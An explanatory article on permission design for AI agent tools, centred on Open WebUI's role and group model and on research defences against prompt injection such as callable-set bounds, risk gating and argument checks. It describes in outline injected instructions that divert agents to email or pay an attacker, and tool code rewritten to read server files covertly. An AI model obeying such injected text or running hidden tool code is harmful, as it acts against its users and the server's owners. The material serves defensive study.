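# Restricting AI agents' tools by user permission, and why the right to write tools amounts to shell access

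## Tools, roles and the platforms that connect them

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot look up today's weather, query a company's database or send an email. To do these things it needs a *tool*, which is a piece of code or a service that the model can call by name with arguments, the way a program calls a function. An *agent* is a model that works through a task by calling tools.

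A platform is the software that connects the model to the tools. It keeps the conversation, holds the list of tools and runs them. When many people share one platform, its administrators decide whether each person can have the model call tools that others wrote, and whether that person can write tools. The second permission grants far more access than the first, though the two may be only a few lines apart on a settings page. The developers of Open WebUI, a chat platform that organisations run on their own servers, equate the right to write tools with shell access, meaning a command line on the server.

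### The path of a tool call

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* uses examples like a user asking about the weather in Paris, and it divides such an exchange into five steps.

1. The platform sends the model the question together with a list of tools. Each entry has a name (`get_weather`), a description of when to use it, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts. Here that is a location.
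2. The model returns a tool call in place of an answer: the name `get_weather`, the argument "Paris", and an identifier that ties the eventual result to this call.
3. The platform runs the code behind that name with that argument.
4. The platform sends the whole exchange back to the model with the result added, say 25 degrees.
5. The model writes a sentence for the user, or returns another tool call, in which case steps 3 and 4 repeat.

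The model receives only the tool's name, description and schema, which OpenAI's software inserts into the text at the start of the conversation. It does not receive the code in step 3. The tool call in step 2 is only a proposal in the form of text, and nothing outside the conversation changes until the platform runs code.

Open WebUI's programming interface makes this easy to see, because the same proposal can meet two different fates. According to Open WebUI's *Server-Side Tool Calling over the API*, a streaming request that identifies a chat and a message within it sets off the full loop: the server executes each call with the credentials and permissions of the user who asked, feeds the result back, and carries on until the model stops calling tools. Leave those two identifiers out, in the same default mode, and the server hands the tool calls back unexecuted. The model may have produced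 exactly the same output both times. In the second case no search takes place and no email goes out, unless the script that sent the request does the work itself. (An older "legacy" mode runs a single round of tools before the model answers, and the developers no longer support it.)

The useful place to check permissions is on the server, after the model proposes a tool call and before the call runs, because the server can block any call the model writes.

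This matters because the model's proposals do not always reflect what the user wants. *Prompt injection* is text in a message, web page or file that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. A tool that fetches web pages makes this possible because step 4 adds a stranger's words to the conversation, and the model may treat them as the user's. If it does, the next tool call follows the stranger's instructions, but the server still runs it with the user's permissions.

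### Open WebUI and its accounts

In Open WebUI's *Security Policy*, last updated on 15 November 2026, the maintainers describe the software as self-hosted, single-tenant, authenticated and role-based. In plainer words, an organisation runs it on a machine of its own choosing, one instance serves one organisation, people sign in before they reach anything of substance, and what they can do afterwards depends on the kind of account they have. (A page about outside tool servers, Open WebUI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, has "multi-tenant" instead. The writers there seem to mean many users on one server, and the security policy is the document by which the maintainers judge vulnerability reports.)

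Open WebUI's *Roles* describes three kinds of account. An administrator has full control and bypasses most permission checks, and the first account on a new installation automatically becomes one. Administrators still need explicit permission to create API keys, which scripts use to sign in, and a setting can stop them from reading other people's chats. But the security policy puts all the administrators of an instance inside a single trust boundary, so the software isn't designed to protect the server from any of them.

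A pending account cannot do or see anything until an administrator promotes it. Organisations that open an instance to the public can make every new account pending by default.

Everybody else is an ordinary user, the role for which permissions matter. Ordinary users have only the capabilities granted by the administrator's defaults for everyone or by the groups they belong to. Open WebUI's *Authentication & Access* describes a scheme in which groups can add permissions but not remove them. Individual resources, such as a model, a collection of documents or a Tool, start out private, and their creator chooses whom to share them with. A script that uses someone's API key has the same permissions as that person has in the browser.

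### Where the code runs

Open WebUI has two kinds of Python plugin and gives them ordinary words as names, so the capital letters carry some weight. A Tool is something the model can call. A Function changes the platform itself. (OpenAI's "function calling" is another name for tool calling and has nothing to do with Open WebUI's Functions.)

Open WebUI's introduction to plugins, *The Feature You're Waiting For Might Already Be a Plugin* (2026), divides Functions into four types. A Pipe appears in the model menu, but its author's code produces the answers. A Filter rewrites or rejects messages going to or from the model, for example to remove customers' names. An Action puts a button under a reply. An Event, added in version 0.10.0, runs when something happens on the server, such as a new user signing up. Several of these jobs involve no model, but their code runs in the same place as a Tool's.

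That place is the *backend process*, the server program that runs the platform and holds its keys, its database connection and its network access. This is convenient because, as Open WebUI's *Extensibility* explains, a plugin needs no extra infrastructure and its author can write it in an editor inside the platform. But plugins and the platform also share one processor and one pool of memory. If a plugin blocks the process while it waits for something, it stalls every other user's requests until it finishes. This can happen without an attacker, for example through a badly written weather Tool.

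Open WebUI has built-in tools that need no plugin and that an administrator only has to switch on. Its guide for new installations lists web search, image generation, a code interpreter and a memory for facts about the user among them.

Instead of running code in its backend process, Open WebUI can use an external tool server, a separate program that it reaches over HTTP. Some of these servers publish their operations in OpenAPI, a standard format for describing web services. Others use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. MCP is now very common. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times the level at the start of the year.

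The path of the call barely changes. As OpenAI's *MCP server* describes it, the client discovers which tools the server offers, the model selects one and supplies arguments, and the server validates the request, does the work and returns a result. The difference is whose computer does the work. A weather server on another machine can crash or be compromised without its code ever having run inside Open WebUI. Its results still reach the model, so moving the code elsewhere does not remove the risk of prompt injection.

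| Kind of extension | Where its code runs | Who can add one |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Backend process | Administrators, and users with the `workspace.tools` permission |
| Function | Backend process | Administrators only |
| OpenAPI server | A separate program, over HTTP | Administrators, and users with the Direct Tool Servers permission |
| MCP server | A separate program, over HTTP | Administrators only |

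Both permissions in the table are off by default. The last row may look odd, since MCP and OpenAPI servers both run outside the backend process. The maintainers argue that an OpenAPI server offers a fixed set of declared operations, whereas an MCP server can keep state between calls, ask the client for more input, run commands on the host in some setups, and act with the full scope of the user who connects to it. Parts of this argument now look weaker, because the July 2026 release of MCP moved the protocol to a stateless core and Open WebUI does not natively support the type of connection that runs commands on the host. The concern about the user's scope is still fair.

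### Using a tool and writing one

An administrator might, for example, write a weather Tool: a few lines of Python that take the name of a city, send it to a weather service and return the forecast. The service requires a key, which is stored in the Tool on the server, so the user and the model receive the forecast but not the key.

A user with the *right to use* this Tool can have the model call it. The user controls only the name of the city, and only indirectly, since the model fills in the argument. Requests to delete a file or copy the database fail because the Tool contains no such operation. A careless author might leave a gap, for instance by passing the city name along without checking it, but that would be a fixable bug.

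The *right to author* is the right to create, import or change a tool's code. Somebody who has it can put any Python where the weather code would go. The name can still be `get_weather`, and the schema can still take a city. The new code might fetch the forecast as before and also read files on the server, and a person chatting with the model would still see a correct forecast.

Open WebUI's *CVE-2026-0766* (2026), the maintainers' analysis of a vulnerability record that its issuer has since withdrawn, argues that the platform has nothing to validate in a Tool's code, because "the submission is the program the user asked to have run". The platform can check a city name because it knows what one should look like, but it has no such standard for arbitrary Python, so it can't screen out code that does something unrelated to the weather. The analysis also notes that the server runs the saved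 code whenever the Tool is used. If a colleague asks about Paris a week later, the code runs even if its author is absent.

Importing a tool should be treated like writing one, because both put code on the server. Open WebUI has a community library from which users can import plugins into their own instance, and the code appears in the editor before they save it. A user who saves the code without reading it is putting a stranger's program on the server. The company warns that nobody reviews these listings for security and that a "featured" badge guarantees nothing.

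In Open WebUI, administrators can give ordinary users the permission to create Tools, `workspace.tools`. Discourse, a forum program with an AI assistant, also supports custom tools, which are written in JavaScript, but its guide, *AI bot*, lists administrator as the required user level.

### Two meanings of "permission"

So far "permission" has meant a standing right, which an administrator gives to a user or group in advance and which lasts until an administrator takes it away. Open WebUI's feature permissions for Web Search, Code Interpreter and Direct Tool Servers are standing rights, and so is `workspace.tools`. Open WebUI's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* describes three layers: roles, permissions and groups.

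The other meaning is a prompt that asks the user to approve one action. Confusingly, Open WebUI now has this as well, as an experimental control called Tool Permissions, which it announced with version 0.11.1 and which stays hidden until an administrator enables it. Users then choose between "Full access" and "Ask for approval". Under the second setting, each tool call pauses and a card in the chat names the tool. The company's separate Computer product also has a middle setting, which Open WebUI's *Approvals and plan mode* calls "auto". It lets the agent read and search freely, but the user must click Allow before the agent can write a file or run a command, and can click Deny to refuse. The workflow program n8n can send the approval request to Slack, as n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools* describes.

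These prompts protect a user from the model, which is useful when a web page may have added instructions to the conversation. They do little to protect the server from the user, who can click Allow or choose full access. A card with a tool's name on it also doesn't show the tool's code, so an approved call to `get_weather` runs whatever the author last saved. The draft specification of the Model Context Protocol states that servers *must* implement proper access controls, but only that there *should* always be a human who can deny a call.

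The glossary of *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguishes permissions from "prescripts". A permission is a particular form of allowed access, such as permission to read a file. A prescript is a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is necessary. The term "prescript" never caught on.

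Two design principles in the same paper bear on who should be able to write tools. One is *fail-safe defaults*, which means that the system refuses access unless somebody has granted it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that mistakes then do less harm, because a faulty grant tends to shut out someone who should have got in, which people notice quickly, whereas a faulty exclusion lets someone in and may go unnoticed. Pending accounts, private resources and a `workspace.tools` permission that is off by default all fit this principle.

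*Least privilege* means that every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. Open WebUI's plugins do not fit this principle well. A weather Tool, for example, only needs to make one request to one outside service, but because it runs in the backend process, it can also reach the platform's files, database and environment variables (the settings, often including passwords and keys, that a program receives when it starts).

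## How a default-off tool permission is computed

Each time someone tries to save a new Tool, Open WebUI uses their role, the defaults for all users and the groups they belong to to decide whether they may. It keeps no list of approved authors. Separate records, called *access grants*, determine who can use or change an existing Tool.

### Role, defaults and groups

GCVE's *GHSA-p4fx-23fq-jfg6*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, reproduces the check that the server runs when someone creates a Tool. The server checks the user's role first, and an administrator passes immediately. An ordinary user needs either `workspace.tools` or the separate permission to import Tools. Pending accounts never reach this check.

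Permission settings therefore can't restrict an account that was wrongly given the admin role. The operator chooses which role new accounts receive, and Open WebUI offers "admin" as an option, with a warning to use it cautiously. If the operator chooses it, anyone who can sign up can write Tools and Functions, whatever the permissions page shows.

For ordinary users, the server next checks the global defaults, one set of on/off switches that applies to everybody. Administrators edit them on a settings page, and whoever installs the server can set their initial values through environment variables.

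A new group grants its members nothing beyond the defaults until an administrator switches a permission on for it. Groups can also be nested. According to Open WebUI's *Groups*, members of an inner group inherit the permissions of every group above it, but a permission given to the inner group doesn't extend to the outer ones.

The whole rule fits on one line:

$$P(u) = D \cup \bigcup_{g \in G(u)} P_g$$

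Here $P(u)$ is the set of permissions that an ordinary user $u$ holds, and $D$ is the set that is on by default. $G(u)$ contains the groups that $u$ belongs to and every parent group above them, and $P_g$ is the set of permissions switched on in group $g$. The union, written $\cup$, contains everything that is in at least one of the sets it combines. So a user has `workspace.tools` if it is on in the defaults or in any group in $G(u)$.

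The formula only adds rights. If a group's switch is off, that group doesn't add the right, but it doesn't remove the right if it is granted elsewhere. Open WebUI's *Permissions* states this rule as "True takes precedence over False".

This design is reasonable because the order in which the server reads the groups doesn't matter. If groups could also deny rights, the server would need a rule for when one group grants a right and another denies it. Open WebUI has a rule for conflicts in another group setting, the default model for new chats, where only one group's choice can apply. The deepest group in the tree takes precedence, and if several are at the same depth, the oldest of them does. Few people would want a rule like this for permissions, because the right to run code on a server could then depend on which group is older.

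### The switches and their defaults

Open WebUI has about fifty permission switches, seven of which concern tools and code that users bring in or run. An eighth setting, `ENABLE_PLUGINS`, applies to the whole instance.

| Switch | What it allows | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Tools Access (`workspace.tools`) | Opening the Tools workspace and creating Tools | Off |
| Tools Import | Bringing in a Tool that exists elsewhere | Off |
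| Tools Export | Saving a Tool's code to a file | Off |
| Share Tools | Giving other people access to a Tool | Off |
| Public Tools | Opening a Tool to every signed-in user | Off |
| Direct Tool Servers | Connecting one's own tool server | Off |
| Code Interpreter | Having the model run Python in a chat | On |
| `ENABLE_PLUGINS` | Tools and Functions for the instance as a whole | On |

By default, ordinary users can generally use built-in features such as web search, image generation and the code interpreter, but can't add code, connect servers or share a Tool more widely. The server accepts the Tools Import permission alone, although the documentation describes it as depending on Tools Access. Administrators should therefore include users with either permission when working out who can author Tools.

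A user who has `workspace.tools` without Share Tools can still write and run Tools but can't share them with colleagues. Withholding Share Tools limits who else will run the code, but not what the code can reach in the backend process.

Unlike the other settings, `ENABLE_PLUGINS` is not part of the union, so no group can switch it back on. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3639* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, lists its default as true. A new instance can therefore run Tools, although ordinary users can't yet write any. Open WebUI's security policy points to this setting for deployments that don't need plugins.

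Turning the permission off by default mostly protects against oversights. If nobody sets permissions for a new employee's account, or an administrator never opens the permissions page, the employee can't write Tools. The project's own advice is stricter than the default. Open WebUI's *Community Plugins*, a guide to the library of shared code, says that only trusted administrators should create or import plugins.

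However, "off by default" describes only $D$, the first term in the formula, and an account can be added to groups without anyone making a decision about that account. Open WebUI has a setting that puts each new account into a chosen group. If that group or one of its parents grants `workspace.tools`, every new user can write Tools from their first sign-in, while the defaults page still shows the permission as off. Many organisations also copy group memberships from a central staff directory, and Open WebUI then adds and removes people to match. Whoever maintains the directory can make someone a tool author by adding them to a team, perhaps without ever having seen Open WebUI.

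### An invented company with 200 users

An invented company has 200 ordinary users and two administrators. Its top-level group, Staff, has no direct members but contains Sales, with 120 people, and Engineering, with 76. Engineering contains Tool Builders, with four people. `workspace.tools` is off by default, and an administrator has switched it on for Tool Builders only. Tools Import is off everywhere.

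Four ordinary users can write Tools at this point. Engineering's other 76 members can't, because rights don't flow up the tree.

An administrator who wants everybody to be able to edit prompts opens the Staff group's permissions and accidentally switches on Tools Access too. Sales, Engineering and Tool Builders inherit the grant from Staff, so all 200 people can now write Tools.

| Groups with `workspace.tools` on | Ordinary users who can author | With the two administrators |
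|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| Tool Builders | 4 | 6 |
| Tool Builders and Engineering | 80 | 82 |
| Tool Builders and Staff | 200 | 202 |

The change takes effect at once, and browser tabs that are already open reload their permissions. Nobody loses anything, so nobody has a reason to complain. The list of groups gives little away either, because the member count there covers only direct members. Staff shows a count of zero while its grant reaches 200 people. (An administrator who opens the group and switches its Users tab to "Inherited" will find all of them.)

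Suppose an administrator wants to stop a salesperson from writing Tools. Switching `workspace.tools` off in Sales changes nothing, because it was never on there. The editor marks a permission that a parent group or the defaults will keep enabled, but the administrator still has to switch it off in Staff, higher up the tree. Any Tools saved in the meantime have to be dealt with separately, because they are separate objects with owners and grants.

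If the company had wanted to let all staff except one contractor in Sales write Tools, it could not have recorded the exception. It could have removed the contractor from Sales, and therefore from Staff, but the contractor would then have lost the models and documents that those groups share, and an administrator would have had to restore access to them one by one.

To avoid this, Open WebUI recommends separating groups used for sharing from groups that grant permissions. Sharing groups, such as Sales and Engineering, should have every permission switched off. Permission groups should do nothing except grant permissions, and should have a name prefix that identifies them. In the invented company, Staff would then grant nothing, and Tool Builders could be outside the tree. This looks like good advice, but the software doesn't enforce it, so an administrator can still switch on `workspace.tools`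 for Staff.

Finding out who holds the `workspace.tools` permission takes some work. Open WebUI's Preview Access view shows an administrator every model, knowledge base and Tool that a chosen user or group can read, including through parent groups. This helps with checking who can use the weather Tool, but the view lists only resources, so it omits permissions such as `workspace.tools`. To count the users who can write Tools, an administrator has to check the defaults, find every group with either of the two authoring switches on, and collect each group's direct and inherited members.

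### Grants on a single Tool

A permission like `workspace.tools` covers a whole category of action, while an access grant gives a user or group read or write access to one object. For the weather Tool, one grant might give Sales read access and another might give a single colleague write access. A grant to a group also applies to its subgroups.

A user with read access to a Tool can use it. A user with write access can also change or delete it and decide who else gets access, within the limits of their own sharing permissions. Making a Tool public adds a grant, stored with an asterisk in place of a name, that gives every signed-in user read access. Making it private again removes only that grant. A private Tool with no grants is available only to its owner, except that administrators can also see it unless the operator has turned off `BYPASS_ADMIN_ACCESS_CONTROL`. Tool servers that an administrator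 adds to the instance have no owner, so all administrators can use the private ones.

When a request names a Tool, the server checks that the caller owns it or has a read grant for it, and administrators skip this check while the bypass setting is on, according to Corgea's *Open WebUI's chat completion API allows tool restrictions to be bypassed*, an advisory about a flaw that the maintainers have since fixed. The check doesn't depend on `workspace.tools`, so an ordinary user without that permission can have the model call any Tool that somebody has shared with them.

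A read grant is meant to let people use a Tool without seeing its code. According to OSV, until version 0.11.0 the server included the Tool's full Python source in its replies to people who had only this grant. If the Tool was public, every user on the instance could read the source, including the weather service's key if an administrator had typed it into the code. The flaw did not let anyone change a Tool.

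Write grants are closer to permission to author Tools, since changing a Tool means changing its code. Open WebUI advises giving them only to people trusted with the resource as if it were their own, which seems to understate the trust a Tool requires. OSV's *CVE-2026-45395* describes how, before version 0.9.5, a user with a write grant could replace a Tool's code even without `workspace.tools`.

### Designs that can narrow a grant

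An Open WebUI grant gives a user access to a Tool but doesn't limit what the Tool can access for that user. If a company shares a Tool that searches support tickets, each user can search every ticket that the Tool's code and key can reach, unless the Tool's author has written a filter.

*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business platform with 85 tools that builds this filter into its permission system. The first of the system's two layers is a matrix $M$ with a row for each role and a column for each tool. The entry $M[r,t]$ is 1 if role $r$ may call tool $t$ and 0 otherwise. A store manager's row has a 1 under `ticket.create` and `ticket.search` and a 0 under `brand.config.update`. The second layer limits which objects a call can reach, based on the tenant (one customer of the platform), brand, store or user they belong to. When the manager of Store A calls `ticket.search`,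 it returns only Store A's tickets, although the tool can search all tickets.

A call has to pass both layers, so an entry in the matrix that grants too much does limited harm. The matrix is also easy to audit, because an administrator can see which roles can call a tool by reading down one column. Pan and Hou add a risk check that can hold a call for approval. It raises the risk level if, for example, the call would affect more than ten objects. These controls govern the right to use tools, and they depend on the tools' code staying fixed, because somebody who could rewrite `ticket.search` might leave the filter out.

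Business versions of ChatGPT are closer to Open WebUI, because a person can hold several roles and their permissions add up. OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* lists three states for most permissions in a role. "On" grants the permission, "Off" withholds it, and "Default" uses the workspace setting. A member has access if at least one of their roles sets the permission to On, or sets it to Default while the workspace setting is on. If one role has web search Off and another has it On, the member can search.

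If all of a member's roles are set to Off, the member has no access even when the workspace setting is on. In Open WebUI, by contrast, a permission that is on in the defaults is on for everybody. If even one role is left on Default, an enabled workspace setting still gives the member access. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, for example, was off at launch in eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces. Administrators who enable it have to review all of a member's roles, because a role that allows the model overrides one that doesn't.

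Unlike Open WebUI, ChatGPT also has a setting that removes permissions. This setting, Lockdown Mode, is a special role for members who need tighter security. It can restrict live web search, agent mode, some connections to outside apps and other features that use the network, even when an ordinary role grants them. OpenAI evaluates it separately from ordinary roles, so the calculation first combines the permissions those roles grant and then subtracts what Lockdown Mode restricts. The contractor in the invented company is a case for this kind of subtraction, although Lockdown Mode concerns network access and does not control who can write tools.

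On Claude's Enterprise plans, the organisation's settings limit what roles can grant. According to Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans*, roles add up as usual, but a member with custom roles gets a feature only if the organisation has also switched it on. Open WebUI's defaults, by contrast, set the minimum that every user gets. An organisation-wide limit makes it quick to take a feature away from everyone, but it wouldn't have prevented the accident with the Staff group, because the company would have had to leave tool authoring on for its four builders.

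Not every permission in Claude is off by default, either. A new role can use every connector (a link to an outside service such as Jira) with the user's approval for each call, and Anthropic warns administrators that the defaults for new roles are permissive. Claude's auditing tools are better suited to the problem in the example. When two roles give different levels of access to the same connector, the settings page shows a warning that names the other role. Administrators can also view any member's combined rights, with a "Granted by" label showing which role granted each one. If Open WebUI had a similar view, the invented company's administrator could have checked anyone in Sales and seen that the right to write Tools came from Staff.

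## How tool restrictions limit what an agent can do

When a user sends a message, the request asks for certain tools, and the server works out which tools that user may use. The *callable set* is the overlap between these two lists. It contains the tools that the server will actually run for this user and this request:

$$C(u,r) = R(r) \cap A(u)$$

Here $R(r)$ contains the tools listed in request $r$, and $A(u)$ contains the tools that user $u$ may use. Suppose a salesperson may use a weather tool, a ticket search and a calendar. They switch on the weather tool and the ticket search for one chat, then edit the request to add `delete_ticket`. The callable set contains only the weather tool and the ticket search, because the request doesn't list the calendar and the salesperson isn't allowed to use `delete_ticket`.

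The callable set puts a bound on the agent's actions. If $E(t)$ stands for everything that tool $t$ can do, with any arguments it accepts, then every action the agent takes must belong to

$$\bigcup_{t \in C(u,r)} E(t)$$

The salesperson's agent can fetch forecasts and read tickets, in any order and any number of times, but it can't delete a ticket or send an email.

The limit holds even when the model has been deceived, because the model only proposes calls. Prompt injection can change which permitted tools the model calls, how often and with what arguments, but it can't add `delete_ticket` to the permitted set.

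Defences that rely on a model's judgement are less reliable than looking up a tool's name in a set, which gives the same answer every time. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a check which correctly refuses access 99% of the time still leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a probability of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of getting through at least once.

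### What the bound depends on

The server has to check every tool call when the agent makes it, which security engineers call *complete mediation*. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends this instead of giving the agent a broad credential at the start and letting it use that credential freely.

Leaving a tool off the list that the model receives doesn't block access to it, because a model can write any name in a tool call. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, in 544 scenarios, each with a fixed list of six tools. In 96 of them it called a tool that wasn't on the list, often after an error. Those calls were accidental and did nothing because the tools didn't exist. But an attacker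 could put the exact name of a real hidden tool in a web page, and if the model then called it, a server that runs any tool the model names would run it. The Open WebUI flaw that Corgea reported let users call restricted Tools.

The bound is also useful only if each tool does a limited job. If a tool accepts arbitrary code as an argument, $E(t)$ contains everything the code's environment permits, so the bound is still true but hardly limits the agent. The same thing happens if someone with the right to write tools changes a tool's code so that $E(t)$ grows, because the tool's name in the callable set stays the same.

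Tools that operate a web browser are hard to restrict usefully, because the same "click" tool can open a menu or delete an account. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites, where reading a page can be told apart from deleting an account.

### Borrowed authority

Even when the server enforces the callable set perfectly, a tool may be able to do things that its user can't do directly. Computer scientists call this the *confused deputy* problem, after a story from 1988.

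In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory called SYSX, so it had permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. According to a summary of the case by the Swiss university EPFL, a user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output.

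The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. UT Austin's lecture notes *Confused Deputy*, which retell the story, explain that the compiler got authority both from the user, who could write to their own directory, and from the administrator, who had let it write to the billing file. The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to the file, so it let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

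Like the compiler, a shared ticket search tool whose key can read every ticket has access that its users may lack. When a salesperson asks for the personnel department's tickets, the platform checks that the salesperson may use the tool, and the ticket system checks that the key is valid. Neither checks whether the salesperson may read those tickets, so the agent returns them.

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the same problem, in which someone with no account acts with the user's authority. They also note that the model that chooses an action, the user who requested it, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate, so each check can easily cover the wrong one.

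Hardy's solution was *capabilities*, references that identify an object and carry the right to use it. The user would open the debugging file with their own rights and pass the open file to the compiler. The user couldn't open the billing file, so the trick would fail. The closest equivalent for a ticket search is to call the ticket system with the salesperson's credentials instead of one shared key.

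### Fitting the callable set to the task

A user's permissions usually cover far more than any one task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. If the user signs in with an older type of access token that covers all their repositories, the assistant has about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. A token that could only read that repository would be safer, but the user might next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires write access.

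Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested a method called Risk-Aware Causal Gating, which recalculates the callable set at every step of a task. Each tool has a written contract that lists the information it needs, the information it produces, its level of risk and any authorisation it requires. The platform first works out which tools could come next on a path to the user's goal. It then withholds the risky ones that nobody has authorised yet:

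$$V_t = \{\, i \in F_t : \rho_i = \text{low} \ \text{ or } \ \alpha_i \subseteq s_t \,\}$$

At each step, the platform tracks which tools are available, which could usefully come next, and which facts are on record. Each tool has a risk level and a set of authorisations it requires. Suppose the user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget, and the tool for sending email requires the fact "recipient confirmed". Until a trusted step records that fact, the agent can't send anything, even if an instruction hidden in the email tells it to forward the thread elsewhere. If no trusted step can supply the fact, the platform keeps withholding the tool and asks for help.

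The benchmark has 100 tools and 80 tasks in which a dangerous tool looks useful before anyone has authorised it. Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote three injected instructions for each task, 240 attacks in total. They first replaced the model with a simple program that carried out every injected instruction it had the tool for. With all 100 tools available, every attack succeeded. When the platform offered only the tools that led towards the goal, without considering risk, 25% of the attacks succeeded. With gating, none did, and the program still completed all the ordinary tasks.

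They then repeated the last two conditions with seven hosted language models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. For every model, the rate of dangerous calls was 25% without gating and zero with it. The rates are identical across models mostly because of how they built the test. The 25% corresponds to the 20 of 80 tasks that had a dangerous shortcut, and the zero follows from the bound, since no model can use a tool that the server won't run. The more useful finding is that, with gating, all seven models still completed every task that needed a risky tool, but used about 17% more tokens (the units of text that providers charge for).

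The method fails if an attacker can forge an authorisation. When the researchers let injected text write "recipient confirmed" into the record, the program's attack success rate rose back to 25%. The protection therefore depends on who can write to the record. Some of the benchmark's rules also seem generous. For example, reading an email records approval to delete it. Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote all the tasks and attacks themselves, and they say the main gap in their evidence is the lack of a test on someone else's benchmark.

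### Attacks through a tool the task needs

AgentDojo is an independent benchmark that many researchers use. An agent works through office, chat, travel and banking tasks while injected text tries to divert it. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, which combine into 629 pairs. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, compared the tool calls that each user task requires with those that the attack requires:

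- In 524 pairs (83%), the attack needs at least one tool that the user's task doesn't.
- In 85 pairs (14%), the attack uses only tools that the task needs, but with a different argument, such as another recipient.
- In the remaining 20 pairs, the attack has no comparable tool call. Most of these try to stop the agent from working at all.

A list of tools that fitted each task perfectly would therefore make 524 of the attacks impossible but would not stop the 85. In the banking tasks, 42 of 144 attacks are in this harder group, because paying a thief uses the same tool as paying a landlord. A platform like Open WebUI would probably stop fewer than 524, because its permissions cover everything a user may do in any chat. An attacker's instruction to send an email would still work if the user wanted only a summary but had left the email tool on.

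Real lists also leave out tools that the task turns out to need. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measured this with a plain allowlist, which blocks every tool not on it. For each task, a model wrote the list from the user's request and the tool catalogue, before the agent had read anything that an attacker could have planted. The lists averaged about four tools, out of 11 to 28. In one task, the user asks who is invited to a networking event, and the event's description contains an instruction to email an attacker. The list contains only calendar and contact lookups, so it blocks the email.

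Shavit applied these lists to existing logs of AgentDojo runs by the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. On 76 tasks he set aside for testing, the allowlist reduced the share of successful attacks from 45.7% to 10.2%, but it also blocked a necessary call in 16.2% of the ordinary tasks. Replaying logs probably overstates both the protection from attacks and the disruption to ordinary tasks, because an agent that meets a refusal might find another way to do what the attacker or the user wants.

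Results from complete runs are available for AgentDojo's own "tool filter", in which a model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts. The table compares this filter with the allowlist and with ToolFence, which checks arguments as well as tools.

| Restriction | Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist, applied to logs (Shavit) | GPT-4o | 45.7% → 10.2% | 67.1% → 60.1% (estimate) |
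| Tool filter (Shavit) | GPT-4o | 45.7% → 6.5% | 67.1% → 69.7% |
| Tool filter (Li and colleagues) | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 1.5% | 66.3% → 48.3% |
| Tool filter (Li and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% → 2.1% | 59.8% → 42.3% |
| ToolFence (Li and colleagues) | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| ToolFence (Li and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% → 0.0% | 59.8% → 57.5% |

The attack figures from the two studies aren't directly comparable, since Li and colleagues averaged over six styles of attack and Shavit's logs contain only one. In every row, though, restricting tools reduced attacks. The tool filter didn't reduce the number of ordinary tasks GPT-4o completed, but it cut the number the other two models completed by more than a quarter. A plausible reason is that some models are worse at predicting which tools a task will need.

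Shavit recovered some of the lost usefulness by letting the agent look things up in the user's own mail, calendar and files without consulting the allowlist. Injected text then sometimes triggered a search, but the harmful step is nearly always a message, a payment or some other outward action, and the allowlist still covered those. The share of ordinary tasks with a blocked call fell from 16.2% to 8.8%, with no increase in attacks that reached a harmful step. The method depends on classifying the tools accurately, which Shavit did by hand.

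ToolFence deals with the 85 attacks that a list of tools can't stop. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, a separate model turns the user's request into a set of permitted calls and ties each sensitive argument to a source. If the user asks to pay $100 to the company BillPay, the amount and the recipient must match the request. Ordinary code then checks every call, so an injected instruction to pay $100 to "Mallory" fails even though the payment tool is available. When Li and colleagues removed the argument checks, the success rate of attacks on another benchmark rose from 5.1% to 24.0%.

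In a further test, they measured how many of 285 unauthorised calls would pass under increasingly strict rules. Rules that named only the tool let through 89% of them. The figure is high partly because the researchers had deliberately included calls that used the right tool at the wrong stage of a task or too many times. Stricter rules about stage and number of uses caught 226 of the 285. Five calls passed even the strictest rules. All five came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. The account number in each call matched the request, so comparing the two couldn't reveal the fraud.

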